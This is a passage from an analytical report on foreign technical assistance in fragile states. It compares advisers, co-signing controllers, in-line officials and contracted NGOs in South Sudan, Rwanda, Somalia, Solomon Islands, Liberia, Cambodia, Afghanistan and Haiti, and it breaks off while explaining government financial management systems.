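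Practical skills lasted better than planning skills. Hospital staff in Torit had learned to use a blood-count machine and an oxygen machine. In Terekeka, staff paired with a Kenyan nurse were still running the training for traditional birth attendants that they had begun together, and an office in Rumbek still used its mentor's filing system. These tasks recur, and staff can do them with what they already have. An office whose government pays only salaries has far fewer chances to practise strategic planning.

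Several ministries were also losing staff they had trained, who left for charities and other organisations largely because of low pay. Rumbek's hospital had opened with fourteen doctors but now had one doctor and no nurses. Chiwara and Geoffrey had no final survey of results, so their account rests mostly on 75 interviews and their own observations.

### Rwanda's tax authority and a ministry of two in Somalia

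Rwanda's government and its donors held up the Rwanda Revenue Authority as a model. Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen, who deliberately looked for successful cases, rely mainly on a 2004 study and not on DFID's own account of its support for the authority. The study found that revenue rose from 9 percent of national income in 1998 to 13 percent in 2003. The share later reached about 15 percent, the regional average and also Rwanda's level before the war, which means much of the gain was recovery.

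At first, some advisers held management posts in the authority and ran parts of it while they taught. As Rwandan managers became more confident and made more decisions themselves, short visits from specialists largely replaced the long postings. DFID left decisions to the authority's management and board, and paid for a full-time project manager who acted as a go-between.

The authority could set its own conditions of employment, which helped it attract skilled Rwandans returning from exile. It later struggled to keep good staff when private firms, other public bodies and international agencies began to offer better pay. DFID emphasised managers who left for other government jobs. Those moves are a gain for the state, but departures to international agencies would be internal brain drain.

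In Somalia, an adviser joined a ministry that had almost nobody to train. In April 2012 the ministry for constitutional affairs consisted of the minister, Abdi Hosh, and his cabinet secretary, and it had four months left to help replace the transitional government with a permanent one. When staff of Finn Church Aid, a Finnish charity, asked Hosh that month how they could help, he asked for one of them, Mahdi Abdile, a peacebuilding specialist of Somali descent.

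Abdile spent less than five months there, according to Lepistö and colleagues in *‘Embedded’ Assistance*. He organised meetings of 135 clan elders, who were to choose the assembly that would vote on the constitution, and ran workshops on their role. He answered to Hosh, who wrote his terms of reference and had his contract extended. The charity set him no objectives of its own, and he could not simply pursue its priorities. He worked with women's groups to get women 30 percent of the seats in parliament, but women won only 14 percent.

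The transition finished on schedule. Hosh called Abdile's contribution very valuable but said the process would have been completed without him. One of the article's authors works for the charity, so this admission is more persuasive than the praise. The article describes Abdile as a useful supplement to existing capacity. Training a successor was not his job, and the article gives no sign that he did so.

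### What separates the cases

Rwanda stands out most clearly for its local political demand. Its leaders wanted tax revenue and could see each year whether the tax authority had collected it. In Juba, some older ministers were hostile to advisers and saw their better-educated deputies as a threat, so the people most willing to learn were often unable to use what they learned. But Rwanda's tax authority also had freedom from political interference, good pay and returning exiles, so demand does not fully explain its success.

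Length of stay alone does not determine whether foreign advisers train civil servants or do their work. Foreign contractors stayed in Juba for years, and one consultant there said an adviser can "become a part of the furniture". DFID stayed in Rwanda for a long time while individual advisers did less and less. Abdile's short stay suited a task with a fixed end, but it would have been far too short to teach anyone to run a tax office.

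A government that chooses its own advisers is more likely to get ones it can use. South-South Galaxy's *Regional Initiative for Civil Service Capacity Enhancement in South Sudan* describes South Sudan as involved in every phase of recruiting the regional officers. Yet hospital directors told Chiwara and Geoffrey that, if consulted, they would have asked for people from other professions. Both accounts can be true if officials in Juba chose for hospitals elsewhere, in which case the choice was local only in a formal sense.

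Whether an adviser works for the government or the donor depends partly on who can dismiss him. From 1959 a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed graduates in African ministries. When the American ambassador to Uganda complained that the one in Kampala acted as if he were working for the Ugandans, the programme's head replied that he was. In South Sudan's finance ministry, by contrast, an adviser funded by Britain did not necessarily take guidance from Britain and largely chose his own tasks. Government control makes an adviser more useful to the minister, but it does not ensure that he trains civil servants. A minister who can dismiss an adviser may use that power to get more papers out of him, and will make him teach only if the minister wants trained staff.

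Chiwara and Geoffrey recommend clearer instructions because the regional officers' results depended so much on individual initiative. Rwanda's advisers also had little guidance on how to build capacity, but they worked for managers who wanted to take over the work.

### How to tell a trainer from a substitute

An evaluator can learn a good deal from a ministry's files and diaries:

| Where to look | If the adviser is training | If the adviser is substituting |
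|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts of a paper | The official writes the first one | The adviser writes the first one |
| Adviser's hours on a routine task | They fall | They stay level or rise |
| Weeks when the adviser is away | Work comes out late or with mistakes | Work stops |
| The minister's requests | They go to the official | They go to the adviser |
| Results reported to the donor | Tasks that named officials now do | Papers written and people trained |
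| Work unfinished when the adviser leaves | Officials finish it | It stays unfinished |

Any assessment should start with the contract, because an adviser like Abdile could look like a substitute in most rows and still have done exactly what the minister asked. A single sign can also mislead. Work may remain unfinished because the government has no money for it, and an official may write the first draft only because the adviser dictated it.

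How an office works while its adviser is away is probably the most revealing sign of whether the adviser has been training civil servants or doing their work. In July 2016 renewed fighting sent the regional officers in Juba and Yei home for a time. The fighting would have disrupted their offices even if they had stayed, but letters and records from those weeks would still show which tasks the civil servants twinned with them tried to do alone.

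## Foreign officials with signing power: Solomon Islands and Liberia

An in-line official is a foreigner who holds a post inside the host government, with the powers of that post. A minister can ignore an adviser more easily than an in-line official such as an accountant-general, who can refuse to release money. Co-signature is an arrangement between the two, in which a local manager stays in his post but no payment goes out until a foreign controller has also signed for it.

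| | Adviser | Controller with co-signature | In-line official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Beside a local official | Beside a local manager | The government post itself |
| Legal authority | None | A veto over payments | Whatever the law gives the post |
| Who pays him | Donor or contractor | Donor or contractor | Often his home government |
| If he and the minister disagree | The minister decides | The payment waits until someone above them decides | The host government can give him lawful orders, but his home government can also press him |

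Elliot Berg wanted foreigners who did a state's work to hold ordinary line posts, which at least makes their role clear. But an official in such a post who is paid from abroad answers to both the host government and the foreign funder, and nobody can be sure which he will obey until they disagree.

### Foreigners in the chain of command in Solomon Islands

Solomon Islands is a Pacific country north-east of Australia that had about 500,000 people in the 2000s. From 1998, militias from the islands of Guadalcanal and Malaita fought over land and jobs. By 2003, armed men were demanding cheques from the treasury in the capital, Honiara, and former militiamen were drawing police wages as special constables. The government asked for outside help. According to ECDPM's *Provision of Technical Assistance Personnel in the Solomon Islands*, Australia worked with the Pacific Islands Forum and 15 other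 states to send the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI). Its task was to restore order and strengthen the state, mainly by reforming the core institutions of government.

Solomon Islands kept its own cabinet, parliament and courts during the mission. A 2003 treaty and an act of parliament that year let the foreigners in and gave them legal immunities. Foreign police officers joined the national force and could make arrests. Other foreigners took posts in the finance ministry, the courts, the public prosecutor's office and the prisons, or worked in the audit office. By a widely cited estimate, Australia spent about A$2.6 billion on the mission in its first ten years, mostly on policing and justice. That is roughly A$5,000 for each Solomon Islander.

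The finance ministry changed quickly. Once the treasury was safe from gunmen, public servants began to receive their wages on time, and the government took the special constables off the payroll. Tax and customs revenue rose. In 2005 foreign creditors agreed to easier terms, and the government promised not to take out new loans. Its debt fell from well over half of national income to less than a third by the early 2010s.

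The foreign officials' share of this is harder to judge. Logging companies, which pay export duty, were cutting timber very fast, and any government would have collected more tax once the fighting stopped. Protecting the treasury is more clearly the foreign officials' achievement, because no local official could have done it alone.

### The quarrel of 2006 and 2007

After an election in April 2006, rioters burned much of Honiara's Chinatown. Manasseh Sogavare became prime minister the next month. According to a commentary in the Solomon Star, his cabinet included politicians accused of helping to start the riots. He then tried to appoint as attorney-general a lawyer whom Australia wanted to extradite. In October 2006 police officers, including Australians, forced their way into the prime minister's office to look for evidence about how the lawyer had entered the country.

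The police commissioner at the time, Shane Castles, was an Australian in an in-line post, so he formally served Solomon Islands. A local commissioner who took police independence seriously might have ordered the same search. But the prime minister was in a dispute with Australia, so he had reason to see the search as Australia's doing. His government expelled the Australian High Commissioner and refused to let Castles return from leave.

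The host government won that dispute because it could keep one man out of the country, but it could not easily remove the whole mission, which had a treaty behind it and wide public support. In December 2007 parliament voted Sogavare out. Scoop's *PM Addresses Foreign Ministers Committee On RAMSI* reported in 2008 that the new government had withdrawn his rejection of a review of the mission and planned a parliamentary committee to consider it.

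According to the commentary in the Solomon Star, the mission's larger aims, such as "good governance" and a more liberal economy, never had much support among elected politicians and faded after these two years. As Solomon Islanders filled more of the posts, the foreigners increasingly became advisers. In 2013 the soldiers left and most civilian work moved into Australia's ordinary aid programme. The remaining police mission closed in June 2017.

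### Honiara's offices after the mission

The finance ministry seems to have kept some of its gains. A commentator for Devpolicy (2013) counted its Economic Reform Unit, which had foreigners in both line and advisory posts, among the mission's successes. But he argued that the mission had put much effort into younger officials while the generation before them still controlled the institutions. A review for Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, followed the next year because of concern that improvements in central offices were not reaching the ministries that deliver services.

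The lands office is an example of the uneven record. A critic in Devpolicy's *Solomon Islands post-RAMSI* alleges that officials gave out urban land corruptly, on the grounds that the commissioner of lands had held no public tender for government land in ten years. A witness at a Solomon Islands Parliament hearing on the mission had said that it made most progress where Solomon Islanders themselves saw a need for change. Officials wanted their wages on time, but those who gain from handing out land have little reason to want tenders.

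In the justice system, Solomon Islanders later took over as public prosecutor and as public solicitor, who heads the legal aid office. Australia was still paying for capacity building there in 2025. The group that directs the programme has one Australian member and four senior Solomon Islanders, including the chief justice, according to DFAT (2025).

The police took longest to return to local command. Foreigners held the commissioner's post for most of the time between 2003 and 2020, when a Solomon Islander, Mostyn Mangau, took over. In November 2021 rioters again burned buildings in Chinatown, and the government called in police and soldiers from Australia and other neighbours. The government signed a security pact with China in 2022. In December 2024 Australia promised A$190 million over four years to expand and train the police force.

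### Liberia signs under pressure

Liberia had come under this kind of foreign control before, when an American official took charge of its customs in 1912 as a condition of a foreign loan. By early 2005 audits for the European Commission had found widespread corruption in the ministries and state companies that the warring factions had shared out after the peace of 2003. Donors threatened to stop their aid. According to UNMIL, the UN mission there, the transitional government gave way only when it realised the threat was real. VOA reported that its chairman, Gyude Bryant, who denied any wrongdoing, had at first refused to sign.

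The agreement of September 2005 created the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Programme, or GEMAP. Under the USAID-funded part, foreign controllers had co-signing power at the budget bureau and four state bodies: the fuel import terminal, the ports, the main airport and the forestry authority. The mining ministry soon dropped co-signature because its adviser did not handle cash, and the General Services Agency, which manages government property, had only an adviser.

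President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf inherited an agreement signed before she took office in January 2006. She publicly endorsed it and chaired its steering committee, with the American ambassador as her deputy.

### One payment, two signatures

Suppose the port needs $4,000 worth of spare parts. The details varied between the state bodies, but the payment would go through roughly these steps:

1. The workshop asks for the parts, and a finance clerk checks that the budget has money for them.
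2. The procurement office writes a purchase order, and the foreign controller signs it or sends it back.
3. The parts arrive, and the storekeeper signs for them.
4. A clerk attaches the original invoice and the delivery note to a payment voucher.
5. The controller checks the papers again, and he and the managing director both sign a cheque to the supplier.
6. Later, the finance staff compare the bank statement with the vouchers.

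The controller's signature on the purchase order matters as much as the one on the cheque. At first the airport required the controller to sign only cheques, and the general manager ordered a generator and had it installed at his own home before the controller saw any papers. Under the next manager, the controller signed purchase orders too.

*USAID Activities Under GEMAP in Liberia Impact Assessment Report* (Dod and Nelson, 2008) lists the usual reasons controllers refused to sign: invoices that looked forged, photocopies in place of originals, and requests that were over budget or lacked proof of delivery. A fraudulent voucher could still get through if its documents were in order. The foreign adviser at the budget bureau handled perhaps a thousand requests a month and had no time to look beyond the paperwork.

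Controllers' refusals to sign led to quarrels with managing directors, which the steering committee or its technical team settled. Sometimes the managing director moved to another post, sometimes the controller left, and sometimes both did. The ports went through several controllers this way. The foreign controller at the fuel terminal left Liberia before his contract ended, amid allegations of a conflict of interest over the purchase of accounting software.

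### What the controllers brought in

Revenue rose at all four state bodies, according to Dod and Nelson's figures:

| State body | Before GEMAP | 2007 (forestry: 2006/07) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel terminal | $6.7 million (2003/04) | $11.0 million | 1.6 |
| Airport | $3.0 million (2005) | $4.1 million | 1.4 |
| Ports | $7.3 million (2004) | $17.0 million | 2.3 |
| Forestry authority | $0.02 million (2004) | $0.5 million | 26 |

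The ports provide the best evidence that the controls worked. Cargo grew by only 22 percent between 2004 and 2007, but revenue per tonne roughly doubled. About half of the increase came from rents and storage fees, and the ports had often waived storage fees for officials and businesses. The forestry figure provides little evidence, because UN sanctions had stopped timber exports.

The fuel terminal's profit partly reflects its monopoly. Requiring two signatures made the company more honest about its money but did not make its prices fair. It charged importers about $53 per cubic metre to handle and store diesel, while terminals in northern Europe and the Middle East charged between $7.50 and $25 for crude oil. It also spent more than $1.3 million a year on fuel for its own use, including staff allowances and gifts, although it did not run the tanker trucks.

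Two of the best-known government-wide gains did not depend on a foreign signature. Tax revenue rose by 37 percent in 2006 after the finance ministry introduced a payment slip that taxpayers took to a bank, a system that started before the controllers arrived. *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) credits the General Services Agency, whose adviser could not block payments, with saving $9.5 million in a year by checking how ministries used fuel.

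Cohen and colleagues, whose evaluation USAID paid for, conclude that GEMAP worked and believe that it made corruption harder without ending it. Liberia's score on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption rose from 2.1 in 2007 to 3.1 in 2009, on a scale where 10 is cleanest, although the second score drew on fewer surveys. They could not say how many vouchers the controllers had rejected, because nobody had kept count. USAID mainly counted people trained, and passed its target of 700 for the whole programme within six months.

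Finance Minister Antoinette Sayeh called GEMAP one part of much broader reforms, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2008). The new government also replaced many managing directors in the same months that the controllers arrived, so the revenue figures do not show the separate effect of each change.

### Debt relief

Liberia could not repay its debt of more than $4 billion. Under an international scheme for heavily indebted poor countries, creditors would cancel most of it once the government had completed a list of reforms. GEMAP gave creditors some assurance that the accounts were in order, and its contractor, IBI, links the programme to the debt relief that Liberia received in 2010. That claim is reasonable, but the list of reforms went well beyond GEMAP, and IBI has an interest in stressing its own part.

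Cohen and colleagues expected relief to cut the debt from $4.1 billion to $135 million. They added that this would free little money immediately, since Liberia had not been making payments. The larger benefits were continued donor support and the ability to borrow again. State enterprises, for example, could not take out loans until the process ended. The prospect of relief probably also helped the president defend foreign controllers to Liberians who saw them as a loss of sovereignty.

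### How much the Liberians learned

By January 2010 the USAID programme had counted 1,807 people trained, nearly all of them on the job, but many told the evaluators that they had received too little training. Cohen and colleagues say this was partly because staff thought of training as a course away from the office and did not count what a controller showed them at their desks. But the controllers also taught only the tasks they needed done immediately, and formal courses began only in late 2009. Ministries still seemed overwhelmed and short of trained staff.

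In September and October 2009 the foreign controllers handed their signing power to Liberians. IBI checked the offices six months later and found no serious backsliding, though it was assessing its own work. There were some warning signs. The forestry authority had promoted its head of procurement before finding a replacement, and there were reports of corrupt purchasing at the ports. The state's audit commission had not yet audited any of the offices.

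The programme ended in 2010, but help continued in other forms. Finance ministry staff adopted their accounting software a few functions at a time, and the ministry opened a training school for controllers, according to UHC2030 (2013). The United States funded a five-year, $45 million successor, described in Addis Tax Initiative's *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)*. A still later project again aimed to improve revenue collection and financial control, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*.

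The forestry authority fared worst. By 2012 it had issued private logging permits over roughly a quarter of Liberia's land, and the president suspended them after a public scandal. The controllers had mainly monitored payments, but the most valuable thing the authority could grant was permission to cut trees. GEMAP had helped to write rules for awarding large concessions, and the private permits bypassed those rules.

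The audit commission was still working in December 2024, when allAfrica reported that the presidency had delayed acting on its recommendations, which included prosecuting officials. The commission's auditors were in Washington at the time for meetings with groups including USAID, which the American government closed the next year.

### Shared signatures against foreign command

Co-signature seems better than foreign command for building capacity, because the local manager still proposes the spending and makes the decisions, and the foreign official can only refuse. Under foreign command, local staff may learn to wait for instructions.

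Dod and Nelson judged nearly the opposite, that local successors developed best where a foreign controller was in full charge of the finance staff, because he could train junior staff, give them harder work and promote them. All four state bodies had co-signature, but at the fuel terminal and the forestry authority the foreign controller also ran the finance staff from the start. The airport and the ports at times had two controllers, one foreign and one whom the management or board had chosen, and neither had clear authority over the staff.

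Dod and Nelson's comparison of the airport and the ports is weaker than it looks. The airport's local controller had abused his post, and the airport improved after it got both a single controller and a new general manager. At the ports, the local controller put off training on the new accounting software and kept manual accounts, which he thought were faster. Dod and Nelson saw the delay as a problem, but the software later proved too expensive and too demanding for the ports' computers, and the programme replaced it with a simpler package.

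The 2009 handover also did not follow their plan. They had wanted controllers to come up through the ranks and thought it riskier to hire outsiders for the top job. The Liberians who took over already had long experience as controllers, and some came from the diaspora. Some overlapped only briefly with the foreigners and so got little training from them. The fuel terminal's first likely successor, an accountant with 16 years' experience in the United States, had already left the company but stayed in the state's service, in a senior job at the audit commission.

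Some people learned from having their requests refused. The budget bureau's adviser returned incomplete requests with a note of what was missing, and far fewer needed returning by 2008 than when she arrived. The clerks who learned to fill in the forms worked in other ministries, where she had no authority. At the fuel terminal, however, staff outside the controller's department kept submitting false receipts. Refusals seem to teach people who make honest mistakes but have much less effect on people who are trying to steal.

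The evidence is too thin to show whether shared signatures or foreign command builds more capacity. Co-signing power is easier to hand back, though. Liberia's controllers gave up theirs within two months, while Solomon Islands had no lasting local police commissioner until 2020. But an office needs more than someone entitled to sign, and six months after the handover the fuel terminal still had no finished manual of financial controls.

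## Contracting health and education services to NGOs and companies

Under contracting, the government sets the terms and pays an outside body to do the work. In health and schooling, the contractors are mostly NGOs (non-governmental organisations, usually charities) and sometimes companies. This differs from the arrangement in Liberia, where foreign controllers could refuse payments for work that Liberians did.

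### Running a service and governing it

Running a district's clinics involves hiring nurses, drawing up the rota, ordering vaccines and getting the fridge repaired. Governing them involves deciding what care they must offer, choosing who runs them, paying on time, checking the results and dismissing providers that fail. A ministry that contracts out its clinics stops getting practice at running them, but it can get a good deal of practice at governing them. It needs that practice because an NGO can misreport its results if nobody inspects its work.

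The ministry gets practice at governing only if it does the governing itself. Palmer and Mills (2012), in *Contracting out health service provision*, raise the problem that a state too weak to deliver a service may also be too weak to buy one, leaving the donor as the real purchaser. Something similar can happen without a contract. *District health managers perspectives of introducing a new service* describes a newborn care programme in Ethiopia that started on time because NGOs trained and supervised the health workers, distributed the antibiotics and collected the data. Their help was necessary at first but later deterred district offices from taking full charge.

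### Twelve districts in Cambodia

War had left Cambodia with ruined clinics and, by one account, fewer than a hundred health professionals. A survey in 1998 found that only 39 percent of children were fully immunised. With money from the Asian Development Bank, the health ministry tried out three ways of running rural health services. It assigned twelve districts to them at random and signed the contracts in December 1998:

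| Task | Government running | Contracting in | Contracting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the district | Government health team | NGO | NGO |
| Hiring and dismissing staff | Government | Government, though the NGO could ask for transfers | NGO |
| Setting pay | Government scale plus incentives | Government scale plus incentives | NGO |
| Buying drugs | Government supply | Government supply | NGO, from any source |

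The first two groups received an extra $0.25 per resident a year for staff incentives and running costs, or roughly $31,000 for an average district of about 125,000 people. NGOs in the contracted-out districts could set whatever wages their budgets allowed. They also banned private practice, which many Cambodian health workers relied on because government salaries were low. A manager in a district where the NGO worked within the government system recalled that the incentives there were still not enough to live on. Some staff sold drugs or opened clinics anyway, were fined, and asked to be suspended from their jobs.

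Loevinsohn and Harding (2004), in *Contracting for the Delivery of Community Health Services*, report what household surveys found before the contracts and two and a half years into them:

| | Government running | Contracting in | Contracting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children fully immunised, 1997 | 34.0% | 29.9% | 25.5% |
| Children fully immunised, 2001 | 53.0% | 54.4% | 65.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 19.0 | 24.5 | 40.3 |
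| Yearly spending per person by government, donors and NGOs | $1.86 | $2.82 | $4.50 |
| Yearly spending per person by households | $24.99 | $23.56 | $18.17 |

Immunisation rose everywhere, so the effect of contracting is the additional gain over the government-run districts. Across the seven services named in the contracts, the median additional gain was about 21 points for contracting out and 9 for contracting in. *Cambodia using contracting to reduce inequity in primary health care delivery* (Schwartz and Bhushan, 2004) found that poorer people were more likely to receive care in contracted districts than similar people in government districts.

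Contracting out probably succeeded partly because those districts spent more than twice as much per person as the government-run ones. Contracting in is a better test of management. Those districts cost $0.96 more per person than government-run districts, but nearly all of the difference paid for the NGO's contract, so the clinics had about the same resources and still did better.

Households spent less of their own money where NGOs ran the clinics. Loevinsohn and Harding's figures imply that contracting out cost $2.64 more per person than government provision and saved households $6.82. Bloom, Bhushan and colleagues (2006) are more cautious. In *Contracting for Health*, they find that the saving roughly offset the additional public cost, as patients moved from unlicensed drug sellers and traditional healers to the clinics. Loevinsohn, a World Bank health specialist, co-wrote both papers.

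Bloom and colleagues found that the services targeted by the contracts improved by about half a standard deviation, while other services changed little. The World Bank book *Localizing Development* reports less systematic improvement in the treatment of diarrhoea and in people's knowledge of HIV. Clinics also stayed open longer and staff were absent less often, which should help patients with any condition.

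The trial was also small. Three of the districts meant for contracting never got a contractor, which left two contracted out, three contracted in and four run by the government. Some of the gain may have been offset by losses in other districts, because NGOs with full control could recruit health workers from elsewhere in the country, and government staff they dismissed could return to the civil service in another district. The trial measured only its own districts, so it could not detect losses elsewhere.

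### Ninety-three schools in Liberia

In 2016 Liberia's government handed the management of 93 public schools to eight private operators, some of them companies and some charities. The schools stayed free, and government teachers still taught in them. Researchers had chosen the schools at random and compared them with 92 that the ministry continued to run. They sampled pupils from enrolment lists drawn up before the programme, so that an operator could not raise its average by attracting better pupils (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz 2018, *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State*).

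After one school year, pupils in the contracted schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and mathematics, according to the published version, *Outsourcing Education* (2020), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The operators received $50 per pupil on top of the roughly $50 the government already spent, and some spent a good deal more of their own money. The ministry also gave these schools more teachers, many of them newly trained.

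The ordinary schools got none of this, so the trial shows what the whole package achieved but not whether the ministry could have done as well with the same money. Cambodia's contracted-in districts are better evidence on that question.

Results varied considerably between operators, and Romero and colleagues report that some behaved in unforeseen and potentially harmful ways. The largest operator was Bridge International Academies, a company that runs low-fee private schools in Africa and India. Its contract allowed it to limit class sizes and have teachers replaced. Most of the teachers it inherited left its schools, and because many were still on the public payroll, ordinary schools had to take them. Pupils above the class-size limit also had to go elsewhere. Replacing weak teachers may have helped Bridge's pupils, but the ministry's contract let Bridge pass its difficulties on to the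 rest of the system.

*Beyond Short-term Learning Gains* (Romero and Sandefur 2022) followed the programme for three years. Contracted schools gained most of their advantage in test scores in the first year, and it then stayed at about 0.2 standard deviations. Their teachers used corporal punishment somewhat less, but more of their pupils dropped out.

### Taking the clinics back

Neither trial measured whether the state could run the service again if the contractor left. Loevinsohn and Harding reviewed ten programmes and concluded that contracting was mostly sustainable, by which they meant that the contracts had continued, as they had in seven of the nine programmes old enough to judge. Contracting would also count as sustainable by this definition if a ministry had lost the ability to run its clinics and had to keep renewing the contracts.

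The argument that a state need not run clinics itself is fair for Norway, where the government can inspect doctors and find others when some leave. Private doctors on contract provided two-thirds of primary care there in 2001. In Cambodia in 1998, almost no local NGOs worked in health, so international ones won every contract. In Bangladesh, local NGOs won almost all contracts, so the skills the ministry loses at least stay in the country, which makes it easier to find a new contractor.

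NGOs managed health services in eleven Cambodian districts from 2004 to 2008. In 2009 the health ministry replaced them with "special operating agencies", its own health districts working under performance contracts. *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* explains that the ministry found the earlier contracts too expensive and too dependent on outsiders.

One district's clinics returned to government management over three years, and the level of service stayed high. *From public to private and back again* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2010) attributes this partly to acceptable pay, funded by government subsidies and patients' fees. At the end of that period, the district could run its clinics again, but outsiders still did part of the governing by developing its targets and monitoring its performance.

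Vong, Raven and Newlands (2018), in *Internal contracting of health services in Cambodia*, interviewed 39 managers, health workers, officials and donor staff about the new agencies. The interviewees disagreed about what the NGOs had taught. A manager in Memut, a district that had been contracted out, said staff had managed budgets poorly until the contractor taught them. The head of a clinic there said local people had felt no ownership under the NGO because its managers supervised them closely. Both may be right, because staff can learn budgeting from managers who make all the decisions. A health ministry official thought working with NGOs had done little to build capacity.

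The ministry's monitoring group of four officials was supposed to visit every quarter but went about twice a year, and sometimes only one of them travelled. An official explained that a visit paid $20 a day, while a doctor who stayed in the capital could earn $300 from one private operation. The ministry also relaxed the NGOs' ban on private practice. It let some specialists work four hours a day instead of the eight their contracts required, because surgeons would otherwise have resigned.

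Staff said services had improved, and punctuality and 24-hour cover do seem to have got better. The ministry's figures were too poor to show whether staff were right. Between 2009 and 2012 the agencies' districts did better than other districts on immunisation and antenatal care, but births in health facilities rose more in the other districts. In one district the reported share of births with a skilled attendant fell from 88 to 33 percent in three years, which is hard to believe. The ministry had also chosen districts that were already doing well.

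In Timor-Leste, the European Union first paid NGOs directly, then sent the money through the government, so that the health ministry signed the contracts and listed the services each NGO had to provide in its district. In 2001 the transitional government took over the services and staff and asked the NGOs to continue with technical support, according to *State-building and human resources for health in fragile and conflict-affected states*.

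### Afghanistan's clinics before and after August 2021

Afghanistan used contracts on a much larger scale. In 2003 its health ministry defined a basic package of health services, including care for mothers and children, immunisation and treatment of common infections, and decided to pay NGOs to provide it. Donors encouraged the contracts despite some objections that health care was the state's job, according to *The role of the private sector in delivering essential packages*. The ministry contracted 27 NGOs to cover 31 of the 34 provinces and provided the services itself in the other three.

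Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that access to basic health services rose from 5 percent of people in 2002 to 77 percent in 2006. Estimates like this tend to count everyone living in an area that a provider is supposed to serve, so they are a better measure of where clinics opened than of who got treatment. A survey found that poorer households still faced greater barriers to care. Even so, few governments just out of a war have extended a service so fast.

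The ministry's Grants and Contracts Management Unit ran the tenders, paid the NGOs and monitored their results. Its staff were Afghans, mostly on donor-funded salaries well above the civil service scale. Outside researchers visited and scored a sample of clinics each year, so the unit did not have to rely on the NGOs' reports. An Afghan ministry therefore did much of the governing that foreigners do in many other countries. But the unit's staff, the outside researchers and the clinics all depended on the same donors.

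The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Within weeks, the World Bank and other donors stopped paying the NGOs that ran clinics, because the money went through the government, which the donors no longer wanted to fund. Clinics ran out of drugs and fuel, and staff worked without pay or stayed at home. In September the World Health Organization warned that only 17 percent of the clinics in the main programme were fully working.

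The UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN children's agency (UNICEF) and the World Health Organization then took over as payers. UNDP briefly paid health workers that autumn with money from the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. From 2022 the World Bank financed the clinics through UNICEF. Most clinics stayed open under NGOs, often the same ones as before.

Contracting made this rescue easier. The NGOs already had staff and bank accounts and were used to answering to a foreign funder, so a UN agency could sign new contracts with them without dealing much with the Taliban's ministry. For the same reason, the ministry lost nearly all its influence over the clinics at once. Its Grants and Contracts Management Unit had almost two decades of experience, but the unit's power over the NGOs came from the money that passed through it.

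Contracting was not to blame for the collapse itself, since health and education both depended on foreign money. The government ran most Afghan schools directly, yet their teachers also went unpaid until UNICEF made emergency payments in early 2022. The US aid withdrawal of 2025 closed many clinics that the UN had kept open.

### Haiti: providers without a purchaser

In Haiti, NGOs and churches have provided much of the schooling and health care for decades with little direction from the state. At the time of the 2010 earthquake, about four in five primary pupils went to non-government schools, most of which had no licence. A 1989 law requires NGOs to register with the planning ministry and report to it. Several hundred had registered by the time of the earthquake, while estimates of the number working in the country ran into the thousands.

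Haiti had good health contracts, but they gave its health ministry little practice in setting or meeting targets. From the late 1990s USAID paid bonuses to NGOs that met agreed health targets. Loevinsohn and Harding report that after seven months vaccination coverage had risen by 32 percentage points in the areas the NGOs served, although prenatal care had fallen by 3 points and there was no comparison group. The scheme later grew to cover 1.5 million people, 19 percent of the population. An American non-profit organisation working for USAID negotiated the targets and paid the bonuses, so it gained the experience of setting targets, while the NGOs learned to meet them.

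The ministry therefore had little power over where clinics opened or what they offered. An NGO that lost its funding could close a clinic, and the government had no contract to enforce and no money to replace the clinic. The NGOs' better pay also drew staff away from public hospitals. The drain argument applies only partly here, however, because Haiti's government had never provided schooling or health care to most of the population. It was mostly losing the chance to learn how to provide them, rather than an ability it already had.

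Some NGOs in Haiti worked with the state. Zanmi Lasante, the Haitian partner of the American charity Partners In Health, restored public clinics in the central plateau and worked in them alongside government staff. The clinics still relied on the charity's money, but the health ministry owned the buildings and employed at least some of the staff.

### Who gets the credit

Some writers object to contracting because they think citizens lose respect for a state that does not provide services itself. *State-building and human resources for health* sets out the opposing view, that the state's reputation depends on whether it coordinates the providers. It reasons that the Afghan and Cambodian governments should not have lost legitimacy, because they kept control of policy and signed the contracts. This is plausible, but the review offers no evidence about what Afghans or Cambodians thought.

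The Secure Livelihoods Research Consortium surveyed the same people twice, about three years apart, in several countries affected by conflict, including Nepal, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It found no simple link between receiving a service and thinking well of the government, and little sign that people thought less of the government when someone else ran the clinic or school. People's experience of the service mattered more. Those who had run into problems with it tended to have a lower opinion of the government, while those who had been consulted about it or knew how to complain tended to have a higher one.

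This evidence is limited because people who already distrust the government may notice more problems. Asking the same people twice reduces this bias but does not remove it. People's opinions of officials are also only one part of legitimacy, which includes whether they pay taxes and obey the law. Still, the results suggest that a ministry that contracts out its clinics should keep running the complaints office and public meetings itself, since these seem to affect its reputation more than employing the nurses does.

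Blum and Rogger suggested that ministers may want to take clinics back from NGOs to get credit for them. Ministers lose that motive if citizens already credit the government for clinics that an NGO runs. Contracting may then protect the government's reputation but make it less likely to learn to run the service itself.

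## Installing information systems that local staff must keep running

A computer system needs money and work for as long as an office uses it, unlike a contract for clinics, which ends on a set date. Outside bodies install many such systems in fragile states. The largest is often a financial management information system, the software in which a government keeps its budget, payments and accounts. The World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)* reports that the Bank has financed 171 such projects in 87 countries since 1984.

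### One payment from budget line to cheque

Suppose a district hospital has $48,000 a year for generator fuel and wants to buy $8,000 worth.

1. After parliament passes the budget, finance ministry staff enter the $48,000 under codes for the hospital and for fuel.
2. The treasury releases the first quarter's share, $12,000.
3. The hospital orders the fuel and a clerk records the order. The software subtracts the $8,000 at once, although no money has moved, and leaves $4,000.
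4. The fuel arrives, and the clerk records the delivery and the invoice.
5. A second official compares the order, delivery and invoice and approves the payment.
6. The treasury prints the cheque, and the software adds the payment to the ledger.
7. Later, staff compare the ledger with the bank statement.

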